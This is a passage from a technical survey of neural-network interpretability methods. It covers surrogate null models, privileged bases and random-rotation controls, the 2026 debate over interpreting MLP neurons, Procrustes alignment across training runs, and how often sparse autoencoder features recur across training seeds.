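4. Run the full analysis on each one, including centring, normalisation and any choice of which components to plot.
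5. Compare the real number with the surrogate numbers. If b of m surrogates match or exceed it, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

| Property to preserve | How to make the surrogates | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes and overall drift | Shuffle the steps between successive rows, then add them up again | Arches and dominant components in trajectories |
| Smoothness of each coordinate | Randomise the phases of each coordinate's Fourier transform separately | Whether coordinates share more structure than smoothness produces |
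| Mean and covariance | Draw Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | Rings, clusters and streaks, but not variance shares |
| Vector lengths | Reassign the lengths at random among the vectors' directions | Whether a component's link to a label depends on length |

The choice of null model can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that a trajectory of 1,000 checkpoints in 10,000 dimensions has 80% of its variance in two components. Shuffling the values of each coordinate independently destroys the smoothness that any trajectory has, so the first two components of the shuffled data hold less than 1% of the variance, and 80% looks extraordinary by comparison. A random walk keeps that smoothness and gives 76%, which leaves only four percentage points to explain, and a little drift could account for them. Shuffling whole checkpoints would be useless, because PCA ignores the order of the rows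 and would return 80% every time.

Step 4 matters because researchers often choose what to show after seeing the results. Engels and colleagues, for example, plotted the components that showed each circle most clearly. A fair null for such a plot would come from searching the same pairs of components in every surrogate and keeping the most circular pair.

A surrogate can also fail to show a pattern for technical reasons. By default, jPCA subtracts the average response across conditions. When Lebedev and colleagues simulated a firing order with nearly identical responses in every condition, this step removed most of the signal and jPCA returned noise. A researcher using those data as a null would have wrongly concluded that a firing order cannot produce rotations. Researchers can guard against this error by planting the claimed pattern in a few surrogates and checking that the analysis finds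 it.

A null that preserves too much of the data's structure cannot test the claim. Surrogates that keep all the similarities between the seven days of the week reproduce the days' circle exactly, whether or not the network uses it.

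## Testing whether neurons or other coordinates are special

PCA takes its axes from the statistics of the activations. A network may also have its own preferred axes, called a privileged basis, because some of its operations act on each coordinate separately.

### Where a network breaks the symmetry

Most of a transformer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to write back to the residual stream. The numbers just after the nonlinearity are the neurons' activations. In general, no later map can undo a rotation made before the nonlinearity, as the earlier ReLU example showed. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the MLP's output if the matrices on either side change to match.

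This obstacle doesn't arise in the residual stream, because layers read from it and write to it through linear maps. If a rotation Q turns the stream x into Qx, and we replace every reading matrix W with WQ' and every writing matrix V with QV, each layer gets the same input as before. Infinitely many networks therefore compute the same function with residual streams that differ by a rotation.

Normalisation breaks this symmetry only slightly. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their spread and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Subtracting the average depends on the axes, but it singles out only one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), and RMSNorm, which many current models use, skips this step. The spread is proportional to the length of the centred vector, so dividing by it does not depend on the axes. The next matrix can absorb the gains.

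The optimiser can break the symmetry too. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), the first Adam step points along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam steps along (1, −1) in the new coordinates, which is (1, 0) in the original ones. Plain gradient descent would step along (3, 1) in the original coordinates in either case.

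In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why a few residual-stream coordinates in trained transformers take far larger values than the rest, although the architecture gives no reason to expect this. They ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes, and tentatively attributed the large values to the Adam optimizer.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes. Researchers still have to measure whether they do and whether a person can make sense of them.

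### The random-rotation control

The usual test compares the network's own axes with random ones.

1. Draw a random rotation Q. One way is to fill a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and orthogonalise its columns.
2. Multiply every activation by Q.
3. Repeat the whole measurement on the new coordinates, including the choice of examples and the labelling.
4. If the measurement involves editing a coordinate, edit it in the rotated basis, then apply Q' before passing the result to the next layer.
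5. Repeat with several rotations and compare the scores with those of the original axes.

Two well-known studies of image classifiers reached opposite conclusions from such comparisons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units, then the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. They found that both sets looked equally coherent and concluded that the units were no better than a random basis for inspecting the layer.

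In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and counted the unit as a detector if those regions overlapped enough with one labelled concept. As they rotated a layer of the classifier AlexNet further, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell, although the rotated layer held the same information.

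The two findings are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye the few images that most strongly activated each direction, and those images can look coherent even when the direction mixes many features. Bau and colleagues scored the match across a whole dataset against labels fixed in advance, so a direction that responded to one concept at its highest activations and to many others just below them would score poorly. Their test is better for deciding whether units are special, though it can only find concepts in its label set.

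Neurons can do better than random directions without being the best available basis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations and found that explanations based on the components were more complete and more interpretable.

### How much kurtosis survives a rotation

Excess kurtosis can be used to calculate what a random rotation destroys. Suppose the activations consist of d independent sources with unit variance and excess kurtosis K, one on each axis. The excess kurtosis along a unit direction w is then K(w₁⁴ + … + w_d⁴), a formula from independent component analysis. This equals K when w lies along one of the source axes.

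For a random direction, take a vector g of d independent standard Gaussians and let w = g/‖g‖. The direction w is independent of the length ‖g‖, so

E[g₁⁴] = E[w₁⁴] · E[‖g‖⁴].

The left-hand side is 3 and E[‖g‖⁴] is d(d + 2), so E[w₁⁴] = 3/(d(d + 2)). Adding up d such terms gives an average kurtosis along a random direction of

3K/(d + 2).

At d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, this is 0.4% of K.

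| Source | Kurtosis along its own axis | Average along a random direction, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace distribution | 3 | 0.012 |
| Active on 1% of tokens, at a fixed value | 95 | 0.37 |
| Active on 0.1% of tokens, at a fixed value | 995 | 3.9 |

With Laplace sources, a random direction has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.012. The standard error of a sample excess kurtosis near zero is about √(24/n) for n independent tokens, so it would take roughly 700,000 of them to distinguish 0.012 from zero at two standard errors. If the sources are very rarely active, a random direction through them still has heavier tails than a Laplace variable, because its highest scores come from inputs where one or two heavily weighted sources fire. That may be why random directions looked coherent to Szegedy and colleagues.

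The formula assumes independent sources, but the coordinates of a real activation vector share at least one factor, the vector's length. If lengths average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and directions are uniformly random, every axis has an excess kurtosis of about 0.95. That is about 80 times the 0.012 left over from Laplace sources, and no rotation removes it. A researcher should therefore compare the kurtosis of neurons with that of the same activations after rotation, rather than with the Gaussian value of zero.

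Kurtosis can also pick out special directions in a space whose coordinates are arbitrary. A transformer turns its final residual stream into predictions using one direction per vocabulary token, and if the residual stream rotates, those directions rotate with it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, projected neurons' weight vectors onto these token directions. High kurtosis across the vocabulary means that a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and most hardly at all. Neurons that earlier work had identified with single concepts had a median kurtosis at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 2 7B and at the 95th in OLMo 7B.

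Their method, ROTATE, turns a neuron's weight vector towards higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving far from the original. It then masks the tokens responsible and searches again, which splits one neuron into several directions. A search like this will always find something with high kurtosis, so the directions need a test that doesn't rely on kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write sentences matching each direction's description, then checked whether they activated the neuron more than neutral sentences did. ROTATE's directions scored 0.46 to 0.71, depending on the model and layer, against 0.33 to 0.49 for directions from sparse autoencoders and 0.17 to 0.25 for a random baseline.

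### The 2026 debate over neurons

In 2026, several groups challenged the view that MLP neurons are too mixed to interpret. Most researchers had held that view for several years and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They set every unit outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the preference remained. They also set the units inside the circuit to their average values to check that the preference disappeared. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output coordinates. With a better method for scoring each unit's contribution,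 about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, matching the results from SAE features.

The MLP's output is a linear function of its neuron activations, so it cannot contain information that the activations lack. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons do better because the nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. This is plausible, but the comparison changes the number of axes as well as their orientation, since each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. Rotating the neuron activations and searching for circuits again would isolate the effect of orientation.

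In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

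An audit of neurons alone cannot show that neurons are special, because a generous judge might also find one main function in many random directions. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does include random-direction baselines, but for a different model and a different measure, based on the circuits that neurons take part in.

In another test, Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. They kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations on each token in the expert layers, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. After a random rotation, the coordinates would be close to Gaussian, and the strongest 7.8% of Gaussian coordinates hold only about 38% of the squared length. Discarding the rest would therefore remove most of the signal, so the small rise in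 loss is good evidence that the neuron axes suit the data better than random ones.

How many neurons a model needs per token is a separate question. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the permitted rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read even if each activation is clear.

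inneratom-ai also found a possible artifact. Expert neurons look unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the model routes to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. They had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

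In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron by what it contributes to the output as well as by what makes it fire. They can do this because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the output.

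They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in legal text and an unrelated one in recipes, so the result is compatible with neurons that have several roles. It does mean that context is usually enough to tell which concept a neuron is contributing.

A companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons usually detected it less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered about as well as trained methods. This shows that the neurons are useful, but this paper also did not compare them with rotated axes.

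None of this extends to the coordinates of the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the two spaces should differ because compressing many features into few dimensions is much more necessary in the residual stream than in MLP neurons, and doing it everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, a researcher could read neurons directly and still need a dictionary for the residual stream.

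### Comparing separately trained networks

A privileged basis can differ from one network to another. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* found that image classifiers trained from different random starts, even wide ones, did not converge on a common set of neurons. The result of comparing networks therefore depends on which differences the similarity measure ignores.

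| Measure | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction by the other network's SAE, with no alignment | None |
| Correlation between best-matched neurons | Order of the neurons, and the scale of each |
| Procrustes distance | Rotations |
| Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Rotations and overall scale |
| Canonical correlation analysis | All invertible linear maps |

Linear CKA is an example of a similarity measure that rotation doesn't affect. If the rows of X and Y are two networks' centred activations on the same inputs, the score is ‖X'Y‖²/(‖X'X‖ ‖Y'Y‖), where each norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. Replacing X with XQ, where Q is a rotation matrix, turns X'Y into Q'X'Y, which has the same norm, and the denominator doesn't change either. A high CKA score alongside poorly matched neurons therefore suggests that the two networks' activations differ by a rotation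 or something close to one.

Procrustes alignment finds that rotation.

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations.
2. Divide the inputs into a training set and a test set, keeping related inputs together.
3. Subtract each network's mean activation over the training set, giving matrices A and B.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition A'B = UΣV'. The rotation that brings AR closest to B is R = UV'.
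5. If the networks' activations differ in size, multiply by ‖B‖/‖A‖.
6. Apply the same means, rotation and scale to the test set, and score the result there.

Step 4 works because minimising ‖AR − B‖² means maximising the trace of R'A'B, which equals the trace of (V'R'U)Σ. The matrix V'R'U is orthogonal, so its diagonal entries cannot exceed 1. The trace is largest when those entries all equal 1, which happens when R = UV'.

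Step 6 is essential because a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so it can align unrelated vectors, especially when there are few of them. In three dimensions, a rotation can bring any pair of perpendicular unit vectors exactly onto any other pair. In 4,608 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 27B, a fitted rotation aligns two unrelated sets of 171 random vectors with an average cosine of about 0.99. On new vectors, the same rotation would score about zero. Hollowell's maps between models avoided this error because they predicted emotions left out of the fit.

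When there are fewer inputs than dimensions, some singular values are also zero, so the data don't fully determine R. Low-variance directions cause a milder version of this problem, because noise largely determines how R maps them.

### Are residual streams related by a random rotation?

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how much of the difference between training runs a single rotation can explain. The study used a small transformer trained to check nested brackets, with a 64-dimensional residual stream, and nine public training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

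An SAE trained on one run failed on the others. McCann measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. In the bracket model it was negative at every internal site, and across the Pythia sites its average ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. After Procrustes alignment, the same SAE scored 0.976 to 0.990 on bracket models that shared input and output weights, 0.965 to 0.987 on fully independent ones, and 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia. McCann describes no separate test set, but this probably matters little for the reconstruction scores, because the Pythia data had about 65,000 tokens, far more than the 512 dimensions.

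A bigger concern is that the recovered score can be high whenever the covariances line up, even if the individual features do not. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket model's activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 with the same kind of SAE. McCann's direct check on features is less encouraging. Across the Pythia sites, the average correlation between a feature's activations on two runs rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. Depending on the site, 15% to 51% of features then correlated above 0.5. Rotation explains a large part of the mismatch, but many features still behave differently.

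McCann also argues that the rotation is uniformly random. The distance ‖R − I‖ averaged 31.99 on Pythia, compared with about √(2 × 512) = 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R, the trace of R was about 0.3 out of a maximum of 512, so on average an axis in one run has no relation to the same-numbered axis in another. The eigenvalues of R were also spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation.

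These two results rule out a rotation close to the identity, but they don't establish uniform randomness. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along also has a trace of zero and perfectly evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann rules out this kind of matrix separately, by showing that R is no closer to a reordering of the coordinates than a random rotation would be. A handful of special coordinates, such as the outliers that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah attributed to Adam, would barely affect any of these numbers. We would expect a near-random orientation anyway, because Gaussian starting weights are distributed the same way in every direction and most of the architecture treats all rotations of the residual stream alike.

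One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with this account. Before any alignment, the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia runs matched with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann explains that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated basis. But if the activations rotate, a decoder that reconstructs them has to rotate too. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. The decoders may match because the SAEs started from the same random decoder and many of its directions hardly moved during training. Retraining the SAEs from different starting weights would test this.

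#### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann computed several as differences between two mean activations and applied them to other runs without rotation. In the bracket models that shared output weights, a vector for nesting depth transferred almost perfectly. A vector that suppressed the "invalid sequence" signal needed about four times the strength. A third, for closing brackets, damaged the other models at strengths that had no effect on the model it came from. McCann attributes these differences to the shared output weights, which hold some directions in place while the others are free to rotate.

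The Pythia runs share no weights. Three vectors from these runs, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, changed the outputs of the other models 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, is never negative and records only how much the predictions change, so it cannot show that a vector pushed behaviour in the opposite direction. A vector pointing in an arbitrary direction might well disrupt a model in this way.

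The obvious remedy is to rotate the steering vectors by R first. McCann's abstract describes them as transferring after a Procrustes fit, but the reported experiments use unrotated vectors. McCann's accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction.

#### Rotated states on held-out facts

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing kind of test, though for factual recall rather than steering. They gave one model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", then replaced its internal state at "Germany" with another model's state at "France", which they had rotated and scaled by a single factor. The transfer worked if the answer became "Paris".

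Each map was fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts, with layers chosen on a validation set and results reported on a test set. The facts were split by subject, so no subject used to fit a map appeared in the test set. Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, the median success rate was 41%. Swapping in the recipient model's own state for "France" worked 55% of the time, which is the fairest upper limit for comparison. Random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled pairs never worked more than 2.2% of the time.

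More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large weights, beat the rotation in one of the 20 pairs and lost in 11. A small trained neural network also won in one and lost in 11. Flexible maps can match or beat a rotation on the data used to fit them because they have more freedom, so only a test on held-out facts could show that the extra freedom rarely helped.

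Restricting the rotation to 256 principal components from each model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Rotating from one model to another through a third kept 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy, which suggests that the rotations reflect an arrangement common to all three models and not a quirk of each pair. In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models could already recall. In another test, a rotated state from a second model recovered 18% of the facts that the recipient stored but failed to recall. All of these tests concern factual recall, so it remains open whether one rotation would also carry over other kinds of content.

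## Measuring how much of a sparse dictionary recurs across training seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same network receive identical activations in the same coordinates, so any difference between their dictionaries comes from the SAEs' own training. SAEs from separately trained networks can also differ because the networks' residual streams may differ by a rotation. If only one of several SAEs trained on the same network finds a feature, that feature may still be useful, but a researcher can't claim that the network and the data determine it.

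### The procedure

1. Train at least three SAEs on the same layer of the same network, with the same data and settings but different seeds.
2. Decide whether the order of the data also varies, and report the choice.
3. Remove dead features, which never or almost never fire, and report how many there were.
4. Scale every decoder direction to length 1, then compute the cosine between each feature of one SAE and each feature of the other.
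5. Match the features, either by best cosine or by one-to-one assignment.
6. Choose a threshold, and compare it with the cosines that unrelated dictionaries produce.
7. Report the distribution of matched cosines for every pair of runs, along with the mean and the share above the threshold.

Many studies keep the data order fixed and vary only the starting weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this and warned that it probably makes features easier to match. Varying the order as well is a harder test. Researchers who compare published SAEs should also check that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly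 reflect their common starting weights.

Including dead features can greatly change the measured recurrence. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m. With 256 active features per token, 69% of the features never fired. Only 3.4% of the whole dictionary recurred in both other runs, compared with about 16% of the live features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead keeps only features whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1.

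The measured share of recurring features also depends on whether a feature must match in every other run or in at least one. Suppose a feature has a 60% chance of finding a match in each other run, independently. With two other runs, it matches in both 36% of the time and in at least one 84% of the time. Adding runs lowers the share of features that match in every run and raises the share that match in at least one, so either figure is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

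### Best cosine and one-to-one matching

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so the simplest way to compare two SAEs is to match each feature in SAE A to the feature in SAE B with the highest cosine similarity, even if several features in A get the same match. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS).

One-to-one matching uses each feature only once. A greedy version takes the closest pair, sets it aside and repeats. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

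For example, suppose each SAE has two features, all in one plane. SAE A's features point at 35 and 80 degrees, and SAE B's at 50 and 0 degrees. The cosines are as follows.

| | B1 (50°) | B2 (0°) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (35°) | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| A2 (80°) | 0.87 | 0.17 |

- Best-cosine matching sends both A1 and A2 to B1. The mean is 0.92, and both features pass a threshold of 0.7.
- Greedy matching pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2. The mean is 0.57, and only one feature passes.
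- The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. The mean is 0.84, and both features pass.

The Hungarian algorithm leaves the closest pair unmatched to avoid a very poor match, so it can separate two features that correspond. Best-cosine matching can count the same feature several times. If B2 were at right angles to both A1 and A2, SAE A's best-cosine scores would stay the same even though half of SAE B had no counterpart. Computing the best cosines from B to A as well would reveal this.

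The choice between Hungarian and best-cosine matching seems to matter less in large SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matched features with either method, because the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbours. Best-cosine matching also needs much less time and memory. Their research group, EleutherAI, had earlier reported that a standard implementation of the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match 131,000 features.

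Paulo and Belrose compute one assignment from the decoder directions and another from the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both assignments match it to the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They chose this threshold because it excludes over 99% of the features on which the two assignments disagree.

Some studies also report how often the two assignments agree, regardless of how high the cosines are. Agreement alone is weak evidence that features recur, because an SAE's encoder often resembles its decoder. If each SAE's encoder and decoder were identical, the assignments would always agree, even between unrelated dictionaries.

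### How well unrelated dictionaries match

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, and for large d it is nearly Gaussian. A Gaussian variable exceeds t standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). Among F random directions, we therefore expect about one to exceed t when F·e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln F). The best match among F random directions is then about

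√(2 ln(F)/d).

For a dictionary of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this is 0.16. The formula slightly overestimates the true average, which is about 0.14. A threshold of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above zero, so random directions essentially never reach it.

The features in real dictionaries are not spread evenly over all directions, so a better control preserves their geometry. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair of features reached a similarity of 0.7.

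Two features can clear the threshold and still differ, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of 46 degrees. Chance matches also become common when features share a small subspace. In a plane, a random direction lies within 46 degrees of a given direction about a quarter of the time. The table gives this probability for other dimensions at the same threshold.

| Dimensions | One random direction passes | At least one of ten passes |
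|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | 15% | 80% |
| 5 | 6% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 768 | Practically never | Practically never |

If two SAEs each placed ten features in the same plane at random, nearly all of those features would have a match in the other SAE. The chance level for the full space does not account for such matches. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features fire on the same tokens. Matched features' activations had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature and its second-best match. Arbitrary directions within a shared plane would be unlikely to produce such a large difference.

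### Paulo and Belrose's results

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By their criterion, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

On Pythia, the cosine similarities between matched features formed two clusters, one for close counterparts and one for nearly unrelated features. A mean would hide this split. EleutherAI's earlier write-up reported 53% for two SAEs of the same size on the same layer, using the same criterion. Neither text explains the difference, which is a good reason not to rely on a single pair of runs.

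They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests some features would never recur however many SAEs they trained.

Several training choices affected the overlap:

- Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features.
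- Allowing more active features per token lowered the overlap.
- Longer training raised it.
- On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Very small dictionaries can recur almost completely. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applied a similar test to an SAE with 15 features, retrained with five seeds, and matched 93% of the features on average.

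Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's training loss, which has many local optima. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in an activation can replace one active feature with another.

They also tested whether unshared features were interpretable. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate the feature. Its accuracy averaged 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features that recurred in more seeds scored higher on average, but many unshared features also had good descriptions. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer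 words.

A clear description of a feature doesn't show that another run would find it. Any single SAE also probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Why Song and colleagues found more agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of *Position*, are more optimistic. They measure consistency by the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC),

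PW-MCC = (1/F) max Σ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are unit decoder directions from the two SAEs, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π. It is the mean absolute cosine under Hungarian matching, with no threshold. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160m and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (Pythia-160m) | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream at layer 8 |
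| Features | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training | 8 billion tokens, about 122,000 steps | 500 million tokens, about 244,000 steps |
| Settings | Varied one at a time | Highest PW-MCC in a sweep |
| Score | Share with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | Mean decoder cosine |
| TopK result | 42% | 0.82 |

Part of the gap comes from the metric. If 42% of features match with a cosine of 0.95 and the rest with a cosine of 0.35, the mean is 0.60, which looks much better than a 42% match rate. But the metric doesn't explain the whole gap. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder assignments agreed and 0.33 where they didn't, so the overall mean must have been below 0.72. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so the share of features that match would probably be high too.

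Song and colleagues' training setup also favoured higher agreement between seeds. Their dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and they selected the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia, that was 20 active features per token, the lowest they tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as more features are active. Song and colleagues used far fewer tokens, but their smaller batches gave them about twice as many training steps. Without a common score for both setups, it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

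The two studies seem to contradict each other on L1 penalties. Song and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs scored 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma, well below TopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found L1-trained SAEs more stable. Dead features probably explain much of this difference. *Position* includes every feature in the average, and the L1-trained SAE on Pythia had many dead ones. For example, if 40% of a dictionary's features were dead and matched at 0.1, while the live features matched at 0.75, the mean would be 0.49. Song and colleagues also tuned the sparsity of each architecture separately, so the SAEs they compared were not equally sparse. A fairer comparison would use only live features from equally sparse SAEs.

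Song and colleagues also tested whether cosine similarity tracks meaning. They had GPT-4.1 describe the two features in each matched pair separately, then rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. There were exceptions, including a pair in the second-highest of the five similarity groups whose features both responded to the word "yellow".

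A low score doesn't necessarily mean the features are wrong. In a synthetic test with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 entries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. The spare entries became near-duplicates, and different runs learned different ones.

The results for dictionaries that are too small are harder to interpret. With 800 true features in 20 dimensions, SAEs with 80 entries had a match score of 0.62. But the best match among 80 random directions in 20 dimensions averages about 0.56 when signs are ignored, so that score is mostly chance. The score of 0.82 on Pythia does not have this problem, because the chance level there is below 0.2.

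### Reconstruction converges first

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features become consistent across seeds. Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on a task modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20. At that point, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. With TopK, MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. A researcher who stopped training when the loss levelled off would have wrongly concluded that the features were arbitrary.

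Liu derived the chance level from the distribution of the largest cosine between random unit vectors, and the predictions came within 0.03% of simulated values. Dividing by this level corrects for chance, but the resulting ratios are hard to compare between networks because the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the chance level. In the small transformer, chance was about 0.30, so identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3. On Pythia-410m, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu's SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but chance there is at most about 0.12, so the mean cosine was below 0.6, lower than in the small transformer.

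The Pythia-410m ratios were similar for dictionaries 1.3 to 10 times as large as the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions they use), if training ran long enough. Some of the disagreement between large dictionaries may therefore come from stopping training too early.

High similarity early in training can also be misleading. When Liu periodically reset dead features, a common way to revive them, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. The resets may have caused the jump because they often point dead features towards badly reconstructed inputs, which would be much the same in every run.

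Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar delay when they compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million tokens, but a BatchTopK SAE, which applies TopK's limit on average over a batch, had recovered few of the reference's features.

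| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder assignments agree | They agree and both cosines exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

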